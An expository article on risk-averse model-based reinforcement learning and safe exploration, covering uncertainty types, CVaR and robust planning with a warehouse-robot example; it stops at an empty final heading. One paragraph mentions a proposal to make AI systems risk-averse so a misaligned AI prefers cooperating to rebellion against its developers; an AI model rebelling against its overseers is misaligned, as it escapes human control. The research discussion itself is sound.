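# Risk-averse model-based reinforcement learning and safe exploration: scaling and robustness to model error

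## Safe exploration and the argument for planning with a cautious learned model

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make sequences of decisions from the consequences of its actions. At each step the agent is in a state (for a robot, perhaps its position and speed). It takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, which is a number that scores the step. The agent's policy is the rule that gives its action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each state. The agent learns by changing its policy to earn a higher return, the total reward along a whole trajectory. Most methods discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes the return r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ⋯. With γ = 0.99, an example from the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps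 and 0.84 after 17, so the agent gets a higher return by collecting the same positive reward sooner.

At the start, the agent does not know which actions give the most reward, so it has to explore by taking actions that look second-best but may teach it something. The simplest method, ε-greedy exploration, picks an action at random with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated reward. With two actions and ε = 0.1, it picks the worse-looking action one time in twenty, whether the estimated rewards are 5.1 and 4.9 or 9 and 1. Other methods take account of the gap between the estimates, but an agent that learns only from its own rewards has to act to get those estimates, so it can learn that stairs are dangerous only by falling down them.

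In a video game, an exploring agent risks only losing a life. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a research agenda on accidents in machine learning, describes worse outcomes, such as a robot helicopter flying into the ground or an agent trapping itself in a state it cannot leave. Designers can often hard-code a defence, such as a rule that overrides the agent and makes the helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works if only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them in advance, which is unlikely for an agent that runs a power grid.

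Safe exploration is the general problem of gathering new experience while keeping harm within a stated limit throughout learning, not only at its end. The definition in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) allows poor performance in early episodes but requires expected harm to stay under a fixed budget in every episode.

An agent has to learn about some dangers without encountering them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives the example of learning about tigers by buying either a tiger or a book about tigers, and notes that it takes very little prior knowledge to see which is safer. The hope is that a learned model can serve the same purpose as the book.

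### Learning with and without a model

Model-free methods learn a policy, or estimates of the return from each action, directly from experience, and they need a lot of it. *Reinforcement Learning* cites agents that train on millions of Atari frames, equivalent to many days of play at normal speed, to reach a level that people reach in minutes. A robot-hand controller from OpenAI needed 100 years of simulated practice to learn to manipulate a Rubik's cube.

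Model-based methods first learn a dynamics model, a predictor of the next state from the current state and action. (Many papers say "world model", usually for a dynamics model that works from rich observations such as images or video.) The agent can then try an action in simulation before it tries it in earnest. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, use a loop that many later systems share:

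1. Run the robot with some controller, even a random one, and record each state, action and next state.
2. Train the dynamics model to predict those next states.
3. From the current state, propose many candidate action sequences, each as long as the planning horizon. Feed the model's predictions back into it to produce a simulated trajectory, or rollout, for each candidate, and score the candidate by its predicted reward.
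4. Execute the first action of the best-scoring sequence and throw the rest away.
5. Observe where the robot really ended up, add that to the data and plan again from there. Retrain the model as data accumulate.

The planner carries out the third step. Chua and colleagues' version samples a batch of action sequences, keeps the ones that score highest, and narrows the search by sampling new ones near them. Because their model outputs a probability distribution over next states, the planner runs many rollouts of each candidate and scores it by their average. It discards all but the first action of the chosen sequence so that every plan starts from a real state rather than a prediction that may already have drifted.

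A second family of methods trains an ordinary model-free learner on the rollouts, so the agent can act using the trained policy without searching at every step. Both families rely on the same dynamics model, and both can use its predictions for states where no data has been collected.

Planning with a learned model can greatly reduce the experience an agent needs. On the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, Chua and colleagues' method needed 8 times fewer samples than Soft Actor-Critic and 125 times fewer than Proximal Policy Optimization, two leading model-free methods. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small, unstable unicycle robot learned to race from 11 minutes of real-world driving and clearly beat a conventional predictive controller.

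Fewer trials mean fewer chances for an accident, but this gives only weak protection, since 11 minutes is long enough to break a robot. The stronger hope is that the agent can use the model to predict an accident and choose actions that avoid it. Frauenknecht and colleagues state this hope along with the main obstacle to it, which is that in practice the agent exploits the model's inaccuracies. It settles on behaviour that scores well in simulation because the simulation is wrong. To avoid this, a planner needs some estimate of how far to trust each prediction.

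### Two kinds of uncertainty

Predictions can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the environment that more data would not remove. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a fair coin, whose chance of landing heads stays at one half however many tosses we observe. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge of the environment, and more data can reduce it. *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (Zhang, Cheung et al., 2020) gives the example of an experienced driver in an unfamiliar rental car. She drives slowly and takes corners wide at first, but within minutes she learns how sharply the car brakes and how tightly it turns.

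Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty call for different responses. If a road ices over at random on one night in fifty, the driver can only decide whether to accept that risk. She can learn how unfamiliar brakes behave, but until she does, her predictions about the car may be wrong. Chua and colleagues model the two kinds of uncertainty separately. Each neural network in an ensemble outputs a distribution over next states, which represents the aleatoric uncertainty, while the disagreement among the networks represents the epistemic uncertainty.

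The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than the definitions suggest. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), a widely used survey, concludes that neither is absolute, because changing a model's inputs can turn one into the other. Suppose a robot occasionally slips on a warehouse floor. If its model has no input for moisture, the slips look like chance. Adding a moisture sensor makes them something the model could learn to predict, so the uncertainty becomes epistemic until the model has enough data from wet floors.

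Defining epistemic uncertainty as the kind that more data can reduce also leaves open which data. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, shows why this matters with a small example. There are two places, 0 and 1, and a hidden coin that has been flipped once. Observations at place 0 are random and independent of the coin, while an observation at place 1 reveals how it landed. An agent that collects data only at place 0 keeps exactly one bit of uncertainty about what it would see at place 1, however many observations it makes. A single observation at place 1 would remove that uncertainty.

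The result still holds when the data are somewhat mixed. If a small fraction η of the data comes from place 1, the agent needs on the order of 1/η observations before it learns much. Young therefore splits epistemic uncertainty into a part that shrinks with more of the same data and a part that shrinks only with data from somewhere else. The second part is particularly important for a cautious agent, because its caution determines where its data come from.

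### From dual control to deep networks

Control engineers faced this problem before machine learning researchers did. Dual control theory, whose standard overviews date from 1976 and 1981, divides a controller's decision into three components: a deterministic component that treats the model as perfect, a cautionary component that allows for uncertainty in the model, and a probing component that accepts some loss or risk now to get better data later.

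In *Exploiting Model Uncertainty Estimates for Safe Dynamic Control Learning* (1996), Schneider applied the cautionary component to reinforcement learning and deliberately left out probing. Schneider had in mind an industrial production line that runs conservatively, whose managers would like it to respond faster but cannot accept losing output while it learns.

The test used a simulated cart with a pole hinged on top. The cart had to travel 17 units to a target as fast as possible, and dropping the pole at any time, including during learning, incurred a penalty of one million. A simple linear controller, built from 20 data points, could balance the pole near the target but failed when the cart started 17 units away. A planner that treated a non-linear model learned from 50 data points as accurate also failed, because the path it rated best led far from the states in the data.

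With the same 50 points, a planner that took the model's uncertainty into account succeeded on its first attempt, with a cost of 12,393. The pole never tilted more than 0.13 radians (about seven degrees) on that run. The planner never dropped the pole in any trial, and it became less cautious as it collected more data, with its cost falling to 6,270 by the third trial.

Where data were sparse, the model's distribution over next states was wide, and some of it fell outside the permitted range of states. Any plan that entered a region with sparse data therefore had part of the million-point penalty included in its expected cost. Schneider's planner was cautious because it averaged over this wide distribution and the penalty was so large. It was still minimising expected cost, with no added aversion to risk. The later proposals depend on this mechanism.

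The demonstration was also an easy case because the state had only four variables, the programmer had marked the catastrophic states in advance, and the robot began with a controller that could already balance. Schneider adds that the planner treats the model's errors at successive steps as independent, although these errors are highly correlated when the model is smooth.

Twenty years later, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* listed six routes to safe exploration. Four rely on expert demonstrations, staying inside a region known to be safe, a trusted policy that can recover from mistakes, or human approval of risky actions. The proposal discussed here combines the other two. Risk-sensitive criteria replace expected reward with an objective that gives weight to rare disasters, and simulated exploration lets the agent encounter danger in a simulator first.

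The agenda noted that nobody had yet tested the risk-sensitive methods with expressive learners such as deep neural networks, and that some real-world exploration would probably always be necessary because no simulator captures a complex situation perfectly. "Risk-sensitive" was also a loose label. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) later listed under it rules as different as maximising the worst expected reward consistent with the data, exponentiating the cost, and capping the variance of future reward.

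Zhang and colleagues combined the two ideas in 2020, using deep networks and a learned simulator. Their method, CARL, trains an ensemble in a range of practice environments where crashes do no damage, such as simulations with cars of various widths. It then moves to an unfamiliar target environment, where it runs the planning loop with a cautious score and keeps retraining the ensemble on its new experience.

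CARL was tested with two ways of scoring a plan. One averages only the worse half of the plan's predicted rewards, a form of conditional value at risk (CVaR). The other averages all the predicted rewards and subtracts a penalty proportional to the probability of catastrophe, which CARL estimates from the share of networks that predict one. The training cars were between 0.05 and 0.1 units wide. With a car 0.2 units wide, the planner with the catastrophe penalty was the only one of the methods compared that got round the corner. It drove more slowly and swung wide.

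Recent versions aim to guarantee safety. Wendl and colleagues keep all the models that are consistent with the data at a chosen confidence level and judge safety by the worst of them. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) approximates that worst case with a finite sample of models and requires a plan to satisfy the safety constraints under all of them at once. Both groups prove that their methods stay safe throughout learning with high probability, and both have run them on real robots. However, the proofs rely on assumptions, several of which are also premises of the argument for planning with a cautious learned model.

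### The argument in five premises

The proposal is that an agent can explore safely if it simulates its actions in a learned model and chooses among them with an objective that weights bad outcomes heavily. This holds only if five assumptions are true.

1. The model predicts harmful consequences well enough over the planned horizon.
2. Where its predictions are wrong, its uncertainty is high.
3. A risk-averse objective turns that uncertainty into avoidance of harm.
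4. The hazards that matter are among the possibilities the models represent.
5. The freedom that remains suffices for learning.

Premise 1 requires more than a low average error. Harm is rare in most data sets, so a model can predict a thousand uneventful steps accurately and still get the harmful one wrong. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) argues that good prediction is necessary for efficient planning but does not make planning safe, because safety requires that the model never rank a worse policy above a better one. Planning only three steps ahead also misses a collision on the fourth, while planning fifty steps ahead allows errors to compound because each prediction builds on the last.

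No learned model is right everywhere, so the argument depends on premise 2 wherever premise 1 fails. Premise 2 is also the most openly disputed of the five. Frauenknecht and colleagues hold that, given a model of sufficient capacity, epistemic uncertainty is a good indicator of where model and environment diverge, and they stop rollouts where it gets too high. *Learning from World Feedback* (2026), subtitled "Why Model Uncertainty Fails as a Risk Signal in Model-Based RL", compares ensemble disagreement with signals more closely tied to the hazard, such as the smallest predicted distance to an obstacle. The two positions are closer than they sound, because the first concerns model error and the second concerns danger. A model can be uncertain about something harmless, or quite certain that a wall is ten centimetres away.

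Premise 3 concerns that gap between uncertainty and harm, and CARL's results show that whether caution helps can depend on the choice of objective. In one task, the half-cheetah had to run with a disabled front foot and without hitting its head on the ground. After ten episodes, the planner with the explicit catastrophe penalty earned a reward of about 1,400, and the same kind of planner with no caution earned nearly 1,200. The one that averaged the worse half of its predicted rewards earned 750, so on this task caution about low reward was worse than no caution. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the agent needed to be told which states were catastrophic.

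Premise 4 is easy to confuse with premise 2. The models in an ensemble may disagree where they should about friction and braking distance, yet none may include a person stepping out from behind a shelf. Their disagreement is then informative about friction and braking distance but not about the person. Wendl and colleagues' theorem explicitly assumes premise 4 and does not prove it. The assumption is that, with high probability, the true dynamics lie inside the set of plausible models.

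In CARL's cart-pole experiments, training covered pole lengths from 0.4 to 0.8. At lengths of 1.5 and above, every episode ended in catastrophe with nearly every method, and caution mostly delayed it. The results do not show whether the models failed to represent the danger or whether no safe action existed for poles that long.

The first four premises concern safety, and without the fifth they would justify a robot that stays parked, which breaks no limit but learns nothing. Schneider could leave out probing because the cart's cautious runs happened to produce the data that made the next run bolder. Cautious runs would not produce such data in Young's construction, where an agent that stays at place 0 to be safe never learns about place 1. Wendl and colleagues partly address this problem by assuming that the agent starts with a conservative policy known to be safe. The agent explores with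 a bolder policy and returns control to the conservative one before the harm already done plus the predicted harm can reach the budget.

### A robot with two routes

A small example gives all five premises something to work on. A robot has to cross a warehouse. The short route has a return of 10 if all goes well and −100 if the robot crashes. The detour has a return of 6 for certain. Nobody knows the probability p of a crash on the short route; if it were known, the expected return there would be 10(1 − p) − 100p, or 10 − 110p. What the robot has is five learned models, all trained on the same small stock of past runs:

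| Model | Estimated crash probability on the short route |
|---|---|
| A | 0 |
| B | 0 |
| C | 0.01 |
| D | 0.02 |
| E | 0.12 |

The table shows both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. If model D is right, the short route ends in a crash on one run in fifty. This uncertainty is aleatoric because no amount of study would let us predict which run will crash. The spread in p from 0 to 0.12 is epistemic because p has only one true value and there were too few past runs to estimate it precisely.

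The choice of route depends on whether the planner averages the five estimates or gives most weight to the worst. Under a rule like that of Vignola and colleagues, the short route would have to meet the safety limit in all five models, so model E alone could rule it out. The table doesn't show whether E's estimate reflects a real hazard or an accident of training. Nor does it show whether the true probability might be above 0.12 because of something none of the five models represents, such as a forklift that crosses every day at noon. More runs on the short route would help answer these questions, but a robot that always takes the detour makes none, so its five estimates stay as far apart as they were on the first day.

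## Risk aversion and its equivalence to robustness against a wrong model

A planner choosing between the warehouse robot's two routes needs a risk measure, a rule that turns a distribution of returns into one number. The detour is easy to score because it returns 6 every time. The short route returns 10 or −100, so its score depends heavily on the risk measure.

The five models estimate the probability of a crash at 0, 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.12. A planner that weights the models equally can average these estimates to get 0.03.

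### Six criteria applied to two routes

The expected return weights each outcome by its probability. For the short route it is 0.97 × 10 − 0.03 × 100 = 6.7, which is more than 6, so a risk-neutral planner takes the short route. It would do so at any crash probability below about 0.036.

A traditional way to add caution is to subtract a multiple of the variance from the expected return, which gives the score E[R] − λ Var[R] for a return R. The short route's variance is about 352, so any λ above 0.002 makes the robot take the detour. But unusually high returns also increase the variance, so this score can penalize an improvement. If the detour returned 16 instead of 6 on half of its trips, no trip would be worse than before, but with λ = 0.5 the detour's score would fall from 6 to 11 − 12.5 = −1.5.

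Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, explains this fault by the axioms that define a coherent risk measure. For returns, they are:

- Monotonicity: a plan that does at least as well in every case gets at least as high a score.
- Translation invariance: adding a fixed amount to every outcome adds the same amount to the score.
- Positive homogeneity: doubling every outcome doubles the score.
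- Subadditivity of risk: two plans taken together score at least as high as the sum of their separate scores.

A variance penalty satisfies only translation invariance.

Value at risk (VaR), a common measure in finance, is the return at a chosen quantile. The short route's VaR at 5% is 10, because only 3% of trips crash and the fifth-percentile return therefore comes from a successful trip. A planner that used this measure would take the short route no matter how much damage a crash did.

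Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the average return in the worst fraction α of cases, so it accounts for the size of the damage. The worst 5% of trips on the short route are the 3% that crash and another 2% that return 10, so the CVaR is (0.03 × −100 + 0.02 × 10)/0.05 = −56, and the planner chooses the detour. At α = 1, CVaR equals the expected return, and as α approaches 0 it approaches the worst possible return. For any α of at least 0.03, the short route's CVaR is 10 − 3.3/α. This is below the detour's 6 until α reaches 0.825, so even very mild caution changes the robot's choice. CVaR is also a coherent risk measure.

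The entropic criterion is (1/β) log E[exp(βR)], where a negative β makes the planner averse to risk. *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Eriksson and Dimitrakakis, 2019) approximates it for small β as E[R] + (β/2) Var[R], so a slightly risk-averse planner approximately penalizes variance. As β becomes more negative, the worst outcomes dominate the expectation. The short route scores 6.5 at β = −0.001, 4.2 at −0.01 and −64.9 at −0.1. The right β depends on the units of the reward, whereas α is always a share of cases.

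Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) also uses an exponential utility, but to protect against misaligned AIs, meaning systems with goals their developers did not intend. It recommends training AI systems to be risk-averse in resources such as money and computing power, so that they would choose $40 for sure over an even chance of $100 or nothing. A misaligned AI trained this way would prefer a small, likely payment for cooperating to a risky rebellion. Because this risk aversion concerns what the AI owns, it would not by itself make a robot more careful about crashes or errors in its model.

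The last criterion is the worst case over models, which scores a plan by its lowest expected return under any model in the set. For the short route, the lowest is model E's 10 − 110 × 0.12 = −3.2, so the planner chooses the detour. This criterion does not account for how likely each model is, so one badly trained sixth model could determine the score alone.

| Criterion | Short route | Detour | Choice |
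|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 6.7 | 6 | Short route |
| Variance penalty, λ = 0.01 | 3.2 | 6 | Detour |
| VaR at 5% | 10 | 6 | Short route |
| CVaR at 5% | −56 | 6 | Detour |
| Entropic, β = −0.01 | 4.2 | 6 | Detour |
| Worst case over models | −3.2 | 6 | Detour |

### Risk over chance, over models, or over both

A planner can be averse to the environment's randomness, to uncertainty about which model is right, or to both. These three kinds of risk aversion assign different values to the same route.

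If the planner is averse only to randomness, it computes the risk within each model and then averages over the models. The short route's CVaR at 5% is 10 under models A and B, −12 under C, −34 under D and −100 under E, and the average is −25.2.

An agent averse only to ignorance first takes the expected return under each model (10, 10, 8.9, 7.8 and −3.2) and then averages the worst two, which gives 2.3. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis argue that aversion to ignorance makes more sense for applications such as driving, where the system is nearly deterministic and most of the uncertainty comes from missing information.

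A planner averse to both kinds of uncertainty pools the returns from all the models, drawing a model at random and then a trip from that model. The CVaR of these pooled returns is the −56 in the table. For a single crossing, it doesn't reflect the disagreement among the models, since five models that all put the crash probability at 0.03 would also give −56. The disagreement matters when a run includes several crossings, because the same model is right for all of them. If the crash probability were 0.03 for certain, the robot would crash on both of two crossings with probability 0.0009. Averaged over the five models, this probability is 0.003, more than three times as high.

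Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, built a planner for this pooled risk. The planner starts with a probability distribution over models, updates it after each observation, and maximises the CVaR of the total return. One of their tests was a betting game in which the agent starts with 10 units of money and can bet up to 10 in each of six rounds. The agent does not know its probability of winning a round, but its prior for that probability has a mean of 10/11.

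A planner that replaces the prior with its mean would estimate the probability of losing all six rounds at about one in 1.8 million. Under the prior itself, the probability is nearly 2%, because an agent that keeps losing is probably in a game with bad odds. This gap is reflected in the results when both planners used α = 0.03. Rigter and colleagues' planner hardly bet and kept an average of 9.98 in its worst 3% of games. A CVaR planner that used the average odds lost everything in its worst 3%.

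In the other test, a car had to navigate four kinds of road with unknown travel times. A planner that maximised the expected return averaged 50.2 over all trips and 5.6 over the worst 3%. The risk-averse planner, with α = 0.03, averaged 29.6 over all trips and 23.5 over the worst 3%. Its return was about 20 points lower on average but 18 points higher in the worst cases, which is worthwhile only if those cases are serious.

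These tests favour the method in one respect, because Rigter and colleagues drew the true environment for every episode from the planner's own prior. This guaranteed premise 4 of the argument, that the possibilities the models represent include the hazards that matter.

### Computing CVaR from rollouts

A planner with a large learned model cannot list every outcome, so it estimates CVaR from simulated ones. For each candidate action sequence, it can proceed as follows:

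1. Pick a model from the ensemble at random and keep it for the whole rollout.
2. Simulate the action sequence in that model, sampling each next state from the model's predicted distribution, and add up the rewards.
3. Repeat this N times and sort the N returns.
4. Average the lowest αN of them.

Keeping one model for the whole rollout preserves the link between errors at successive steps, which Schneider's planner ignored.

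The same rollouts can also measure the other kinds of risk. Averaging the returns within each model and then taking the worst models gives the risk due to ignorance. Computing the CVaR within each model and then averaging across models gives the risk due to randomness.

With 1,000 rollouts of the short route, about 30 crash. The lowest 50 returns then consist of 30 returns of −100 and 20 returns of 10, and their average is −56, the correct value. Smaller samples are unreliable when harm is rare. A sample of 100 rollouts contains no crash about one time in 21, and the planner then scores the short route at 10. With 20 rollouts, this happens more than half the time.

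Yu and Rosendo (2021), in *Risk-Aware Model-Based Control*, add CVaR to the kind of planning loop that Chua and colleagues used. Their planner simulates each candidate sequence ten steps ahead, fits a Gaussian to the simulated returns, and scores the candidate by the CVaR of that Gaussian at α = 0.05.

The Gaussian fit smooths out sampling noise, but it also changes the criterion. At α = 0.05, the CVaR of a Gaussian is its mean minus 2.06 standard deviations, whatever the shape of the real tail. For the short route this gives −32 instead of −56, which greatly understates the risk. Like the variance penalty, the fit can also score an improvement as worse. The improved detour, which returns 6 or 16 with equal probability, would score 11 − 2.06 × 5 = 0.7, while the ordinary detour would score 6. The true CVaR at 5% is 6 for both.

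Yu and Rosendo tested the planner on a simulated four-legged walker. With random initial data, its average return was about the same as that of Chua and colleagues' risk-neutral planner. Its returns varied less when a model-free learner had collected the initial data, so the better data may explain the steadier results just as well as CVaR does. Each result averages three runs, and Yu and Rosendo compared total returns but did not measure harm separately.

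### CVaR as a worst case over wrong models

For many risk measures, guarding against bad luck leads to the same calculation as guarding against a wrong model, even though a planner could trust its model completely and still be risk-averse. This equivalence is the main theoretical support for premise 3, that a risk-averse objective turns uncertainty into avoidance of harm.

The link is a second way to write CVaR, known as its dual form:

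CVaR_α(R) = min E[ξR], where 0 ≤ ξ ≤ 1/α and E[ξ] = 1.

Here ξ gives each outcome a factor that multiplies its probability. We can picture an adversary who chooses these factors to minimize the expected return. The adversary can make no outcome more than 1/α times as likely, and the new probabilities must add up to 1.

At α = 0.05 the cap is 20. On the short route, the adversary raises the probability of a crash from 0.03 to 0.60, which leaves 0.40 for a safe trip. The expected return becomes 0.40 × 10 − 0.60 × 100 = −56, which equals the average return over the worst 5% of trips.

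CVaR gives a planner a lower bound on expected return when its model is wrong by a limited amount. For example, if a plan has a CVaR of 6 at α = 0.05, its expected return is at least 6 in every environment where no outcome is more than 20 times as likely as it is under the model.

Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, extended the idea to sequences of decisions. They use a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. They work with costs, so the planner minimises CVaR. Their adversary multiplies the probability of each transition by some factor, and the product of the factors along any trajectory may not exceed a budget η. They prove that the highest expected cost the adversary can cause equals the CVaR of the total cost at level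 1/η. The policy with the lowest CVaR is therefore also the one with the lowest expected cost against this adversary.

The budget covers the whole trajectory, so the adversary cannot use the full factor of η at every step. With η = 20, it can make one bad transition 20 times as likely, or make one 4 times as likely and another 5 times as likely. Chow and colleagues describe this as a limit on the "number of things that can go wrong".

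Rigter and colleagues extended the theorem to a planner with a distribution over models. The adversary then divides the same budget between making bad models more likely and making bad transitions more likely within each model. In the warehouse, each model starts with a probability of 0.2, and the adversary can multiply the probability of every combination of model and crash by 20. Crashes under model E then make up 0.48 of the new distribution, those under D 0.08 and those under C 0.04, for the same total of 0.60. Most of the planner's caution therefore comes from model E, although no rule singles out that model.

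*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to the field, presents the theorem that every coherent risk measure, including CVaR, is a worst-case expectation over some set of probability distributions, called its risk envelope. For CVaR, the envelope contains the distributions that satisfy the cap.

The entropic criterion is not coherent, because doubling the rewards does not generally double the score. It belongs to the wider class of convex risk measures, which *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs* (2023) covers. Under a convex measure, the adversary is penalized for departing from the model's probabilities instead of facing a hard cap. For the entropic criterion, the penalty is 1/|β| times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. The review *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024) traces such equivalences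 to a 2012 result by Osogami for exponential utility.

### Robust Markov decision processes

Robust planning can also start from a set of plausible transition probabilities, which the designer specifies in a robust Markov decision process. The planner then looks for the policy with the highest expected return under the worst member of the set. *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes and their Connection to Risk Measures* (2020) shows that for suitably chosen sets this is the same problem as optimising a risk measure of the total cost. To support the worst-case approach, the paper cites Ellsberg's experiment, in which people tended to avoid options with unknown odds.

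The equivalence does not hold for every set of models. Robust planners usually take the expected return within each model, so they are risk-neutral towards the environment's own randomness. Rigter considers this natural when the robot will run many times and good and bad luck average out, but it gives less protection when a single bad run would be a disaster.

The shape of the set also determines whether the planner can solve the problem. Robust planning is tractable when the set is convex and rectangular. A set is rectangular if the adversary can pick the worst transition for each state and action separately. Suppose we know from past runs that one of two aisles is slippery, but not which one. A rectangular set lets the adversary make both slippery, which isn't true in any plausible model, so the planner is more cautious than the evidence warrants. Without rectangularity the problem is NP-hard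 in general, meaning that no known method solves every large case efficiently, although Chow and colleagues point to some tractable sets that give the adversary a limited total budget.

### Why reweighting cannot raise a probability of zero

The adversary behind CVaR can only multiply probabilities, so it cannot affect events with zero probability, as Godbout and Durand (2025) note in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*. If the warehouse planner had only models A and B, which never predict a crash, the short route's CVaR would be 10 at every α, and the planner would choose the same route at the most cautious setting as it would with no risk aversion.

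Very small probabilities cause a milder version of the same problem. At α = 0.05, the robot takes the short route whenever the average crash probability across its models is below about 0.0018, because even 20 times that is too little to justify the detour. If the average is 0.001 and the true probability is 0.12, the estimate is wrong by a factor of 120, well beyond the factor of 20 that CVaR protects against.

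A smaller α raises the cap, but it makes CVaR harder to estimate. At α = 0.001 the cap is 1,000, and a planner with 1,000 rollouts would base its score on only one of them. That rollout is less likely to contain a crash when the model assigns crashes a very low probability.

The entropic criterion has the same limit, because its penalty is infinite for any distribution that gives weight to an outcome the model rules out. A worst case over models can avoid this limit if the designer builds the set differently. If the set allowed crash probabilities up to 0.1 above each estimate, model A's worst-case crash probability would rise from zero to 0.1, and the detour would become the better choice. The designer must still include crashing among the possible outcomes, and the larger set doesn't protect against hazards that no model represents.

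The equivalence therefore supports premise 3 only when the model gives the harmful outcome a nonzero probability and underestimates that probability by a bounded factor. Otherwise the planner needs another source of caution, such as a penalty on uncertain rollouts or a separate limit on harm.

### Risk over a whole run or at every step

A planner can apply a risk measure once to the total return of a run, which is called static risk, or at every step, which is called nested (or dynamic) risk.

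Rigter illustrates the difference between static and nested CVaR with an example that has two steps, each with two equally likely outcomes. This gives four equally likely runs, and the two worst have costs of 4 and 2. The static CVaR at α = 0.5 is the average of those two costs, which is 3. Nested CVaR assumes the worse outcome at both steps and gives 4.

The gap can grow quickly over a longer run. Suppose the robot crosses the warehouse once a day for ten days, with a crash probability of 0.03 each day and repairs overnight. The expected total on the short route is 67. The static CVaR at 5% is about −92, because even the worst 5% of ten-day runs contain fewer than two crashes on average. Nested CVaR assigns a value of −56 to each day, for a total of −560, as if the robot had a 60% chance of crashing every day. Chow and colleagues make the same criticism of nested risk, which is equivalent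 to robust planning with a rectangular set, where the worst can also happen at every step.

Nested risk is consistent over time, so the best action depends only on the current state, and ordinary dynamic programming can find it by working backwards from the last step. Static risk is easier to interpret but is not consistent over time. It can rank one of two plans as safer at first and the other as safer later, and the best action may depend on what has already happened as well as the current state.

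### The error in a popular algorithm for static CVaR

Chow and colleagues proposed a way to use dynamic programming for static CVaR. Their algorithm adds a risk level between 0 and 1 to the state. The level starts at α and changes after each transition as the adversary uses up its budget. The algorithm finds the best action for each state and risk level, interpolating between levels on a grid. One computation was supposed to give the best policy for every starting α, and many later papers adopted the method.

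Eight years later, Hau, Delage and colleagues showed in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) that it can give the wrong answer even for a single decision. In their counterexample, the agent starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. State 2 pays 10. In state 1, the agent can take 0 or accept a gamble that loses 50 with probability 0.4 and wins 100 with probability 0.6. The aim is to maximise CVaR at α = 0.5.

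If the agent would gamble in state 1, the worst half of all cases consists of the 20% in which it loses 50 and another 30% in which it gets 10, so the CVaR is −14. If it would take 0, the worst half is all zeros and the CVaR is 0. The best possible value is therefore 0, but the algorithm's formula gives 4.

The formula is wrong because it lets the agent choose its action after seeing how much weight the adversary puts on state 1. If the adversary puts all the weight there, the risk level in that state rises to 1, the agent becomes risk-neutral, and the gamble is worth 40. If the adversary leaves the two states equally likely, the agent does better by taking 0. Because the agent can switch between the two actions, the adversary cannot push the value below 4. A real agent has to settle on one policy without seeing any weight, since the adversary is only a device for calculating CVaR. A finer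 grid of risk levels does not remove the error.

Godbout and Durand prove that the value computed for any policy of this kind is never below the policy's true CVaR. Any error in the method therefore makes a policy look safer than it is.

Hau and colleagues list Rigter and colleagues' planner among the affected work, along with an application to automated vehicles. The counterexample undermines the claim that the planner would find the best policy with enough computation. It does not change the betting and driving results, which come from running the policies for 2,000 episodes and measuring their returns.

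Godbout and Durand also show that no single policy of this kind is best for every starting α, using a version of the counterexample with three actions in state 1. The best action is different for α = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, but the agent always reaches state 1 with a risk level of 0.5. A policy that depends only on the state and the risk level would therefore have to take three different actions at the same state and risk level. Better computation cannot solve this, so they recommend training a separate policy for each target risk level. They leave open whether the method can be made exact for one chosen level.

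### Which planning methods survive

The error arises when the planner treats the adversary's budget as part of the state and optimises over it. Hau and colleagues prove that the same decomposition correctly evaluates a fixed policy whose actions do not depend on the risk level, so it can still be used to check a policy found by another method.

Dynamic programming also remains valid for static CVaR if the state includes the return collected so far instead of the risk level. This approach uses a third way to write CVaR:

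CVaR_α(R) = max over w of { w − E[max(w − R, 0)]/α }.

For a fixed threshold w, the planner only has to minimise the expected shortfall below w, which is an ordinary expected-value problem once the state includes the running total. An outer search then finds the best w. On the short route the best threshold is 10, where the expected shortfall is 0.03 × 110 = 3.3, and the formula gives 10 − 3.3/0.05 = −56 again. The drawback is that the running total has no fixed range, which makes the computation harder. The faulty method was attractive because it uses a risk level instead, which always lies between 0 and 1.

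Policy-gradient methods avoid the decomposition by adjusting the policy directly to improve the CVaR of sampled returns, but they can get stuck at a policy that no small change improves. In Rigter and colleagues' betting game, such a method kept an average of 2.9 in its worst 3% of games, whereas not betting would have kept 10. Hau and colleagues also prove that a similar decomposition works for VaR, but VaR does not account for how bad the worst cases are.

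Sampling planners are also unaffected, because they score each fixed action sequence by complete simulated rollouts and need no decomposition. Their estimates are correct for the model, up to sampling error, unless they fit the wrong distribution to the returns. However, a planner like Yu and Rosendo's applies CVaR to only the next ten steps each time it replans, so its score leaves out losses the robot has already suffered and harm beyond the tenth step. Choosing a low-risk sequence at every step therefore does not guarantee the best CVaR for the whole run, which an engineer would have to measure on complete runs.

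## How prediction errors grow and become unsafe actions

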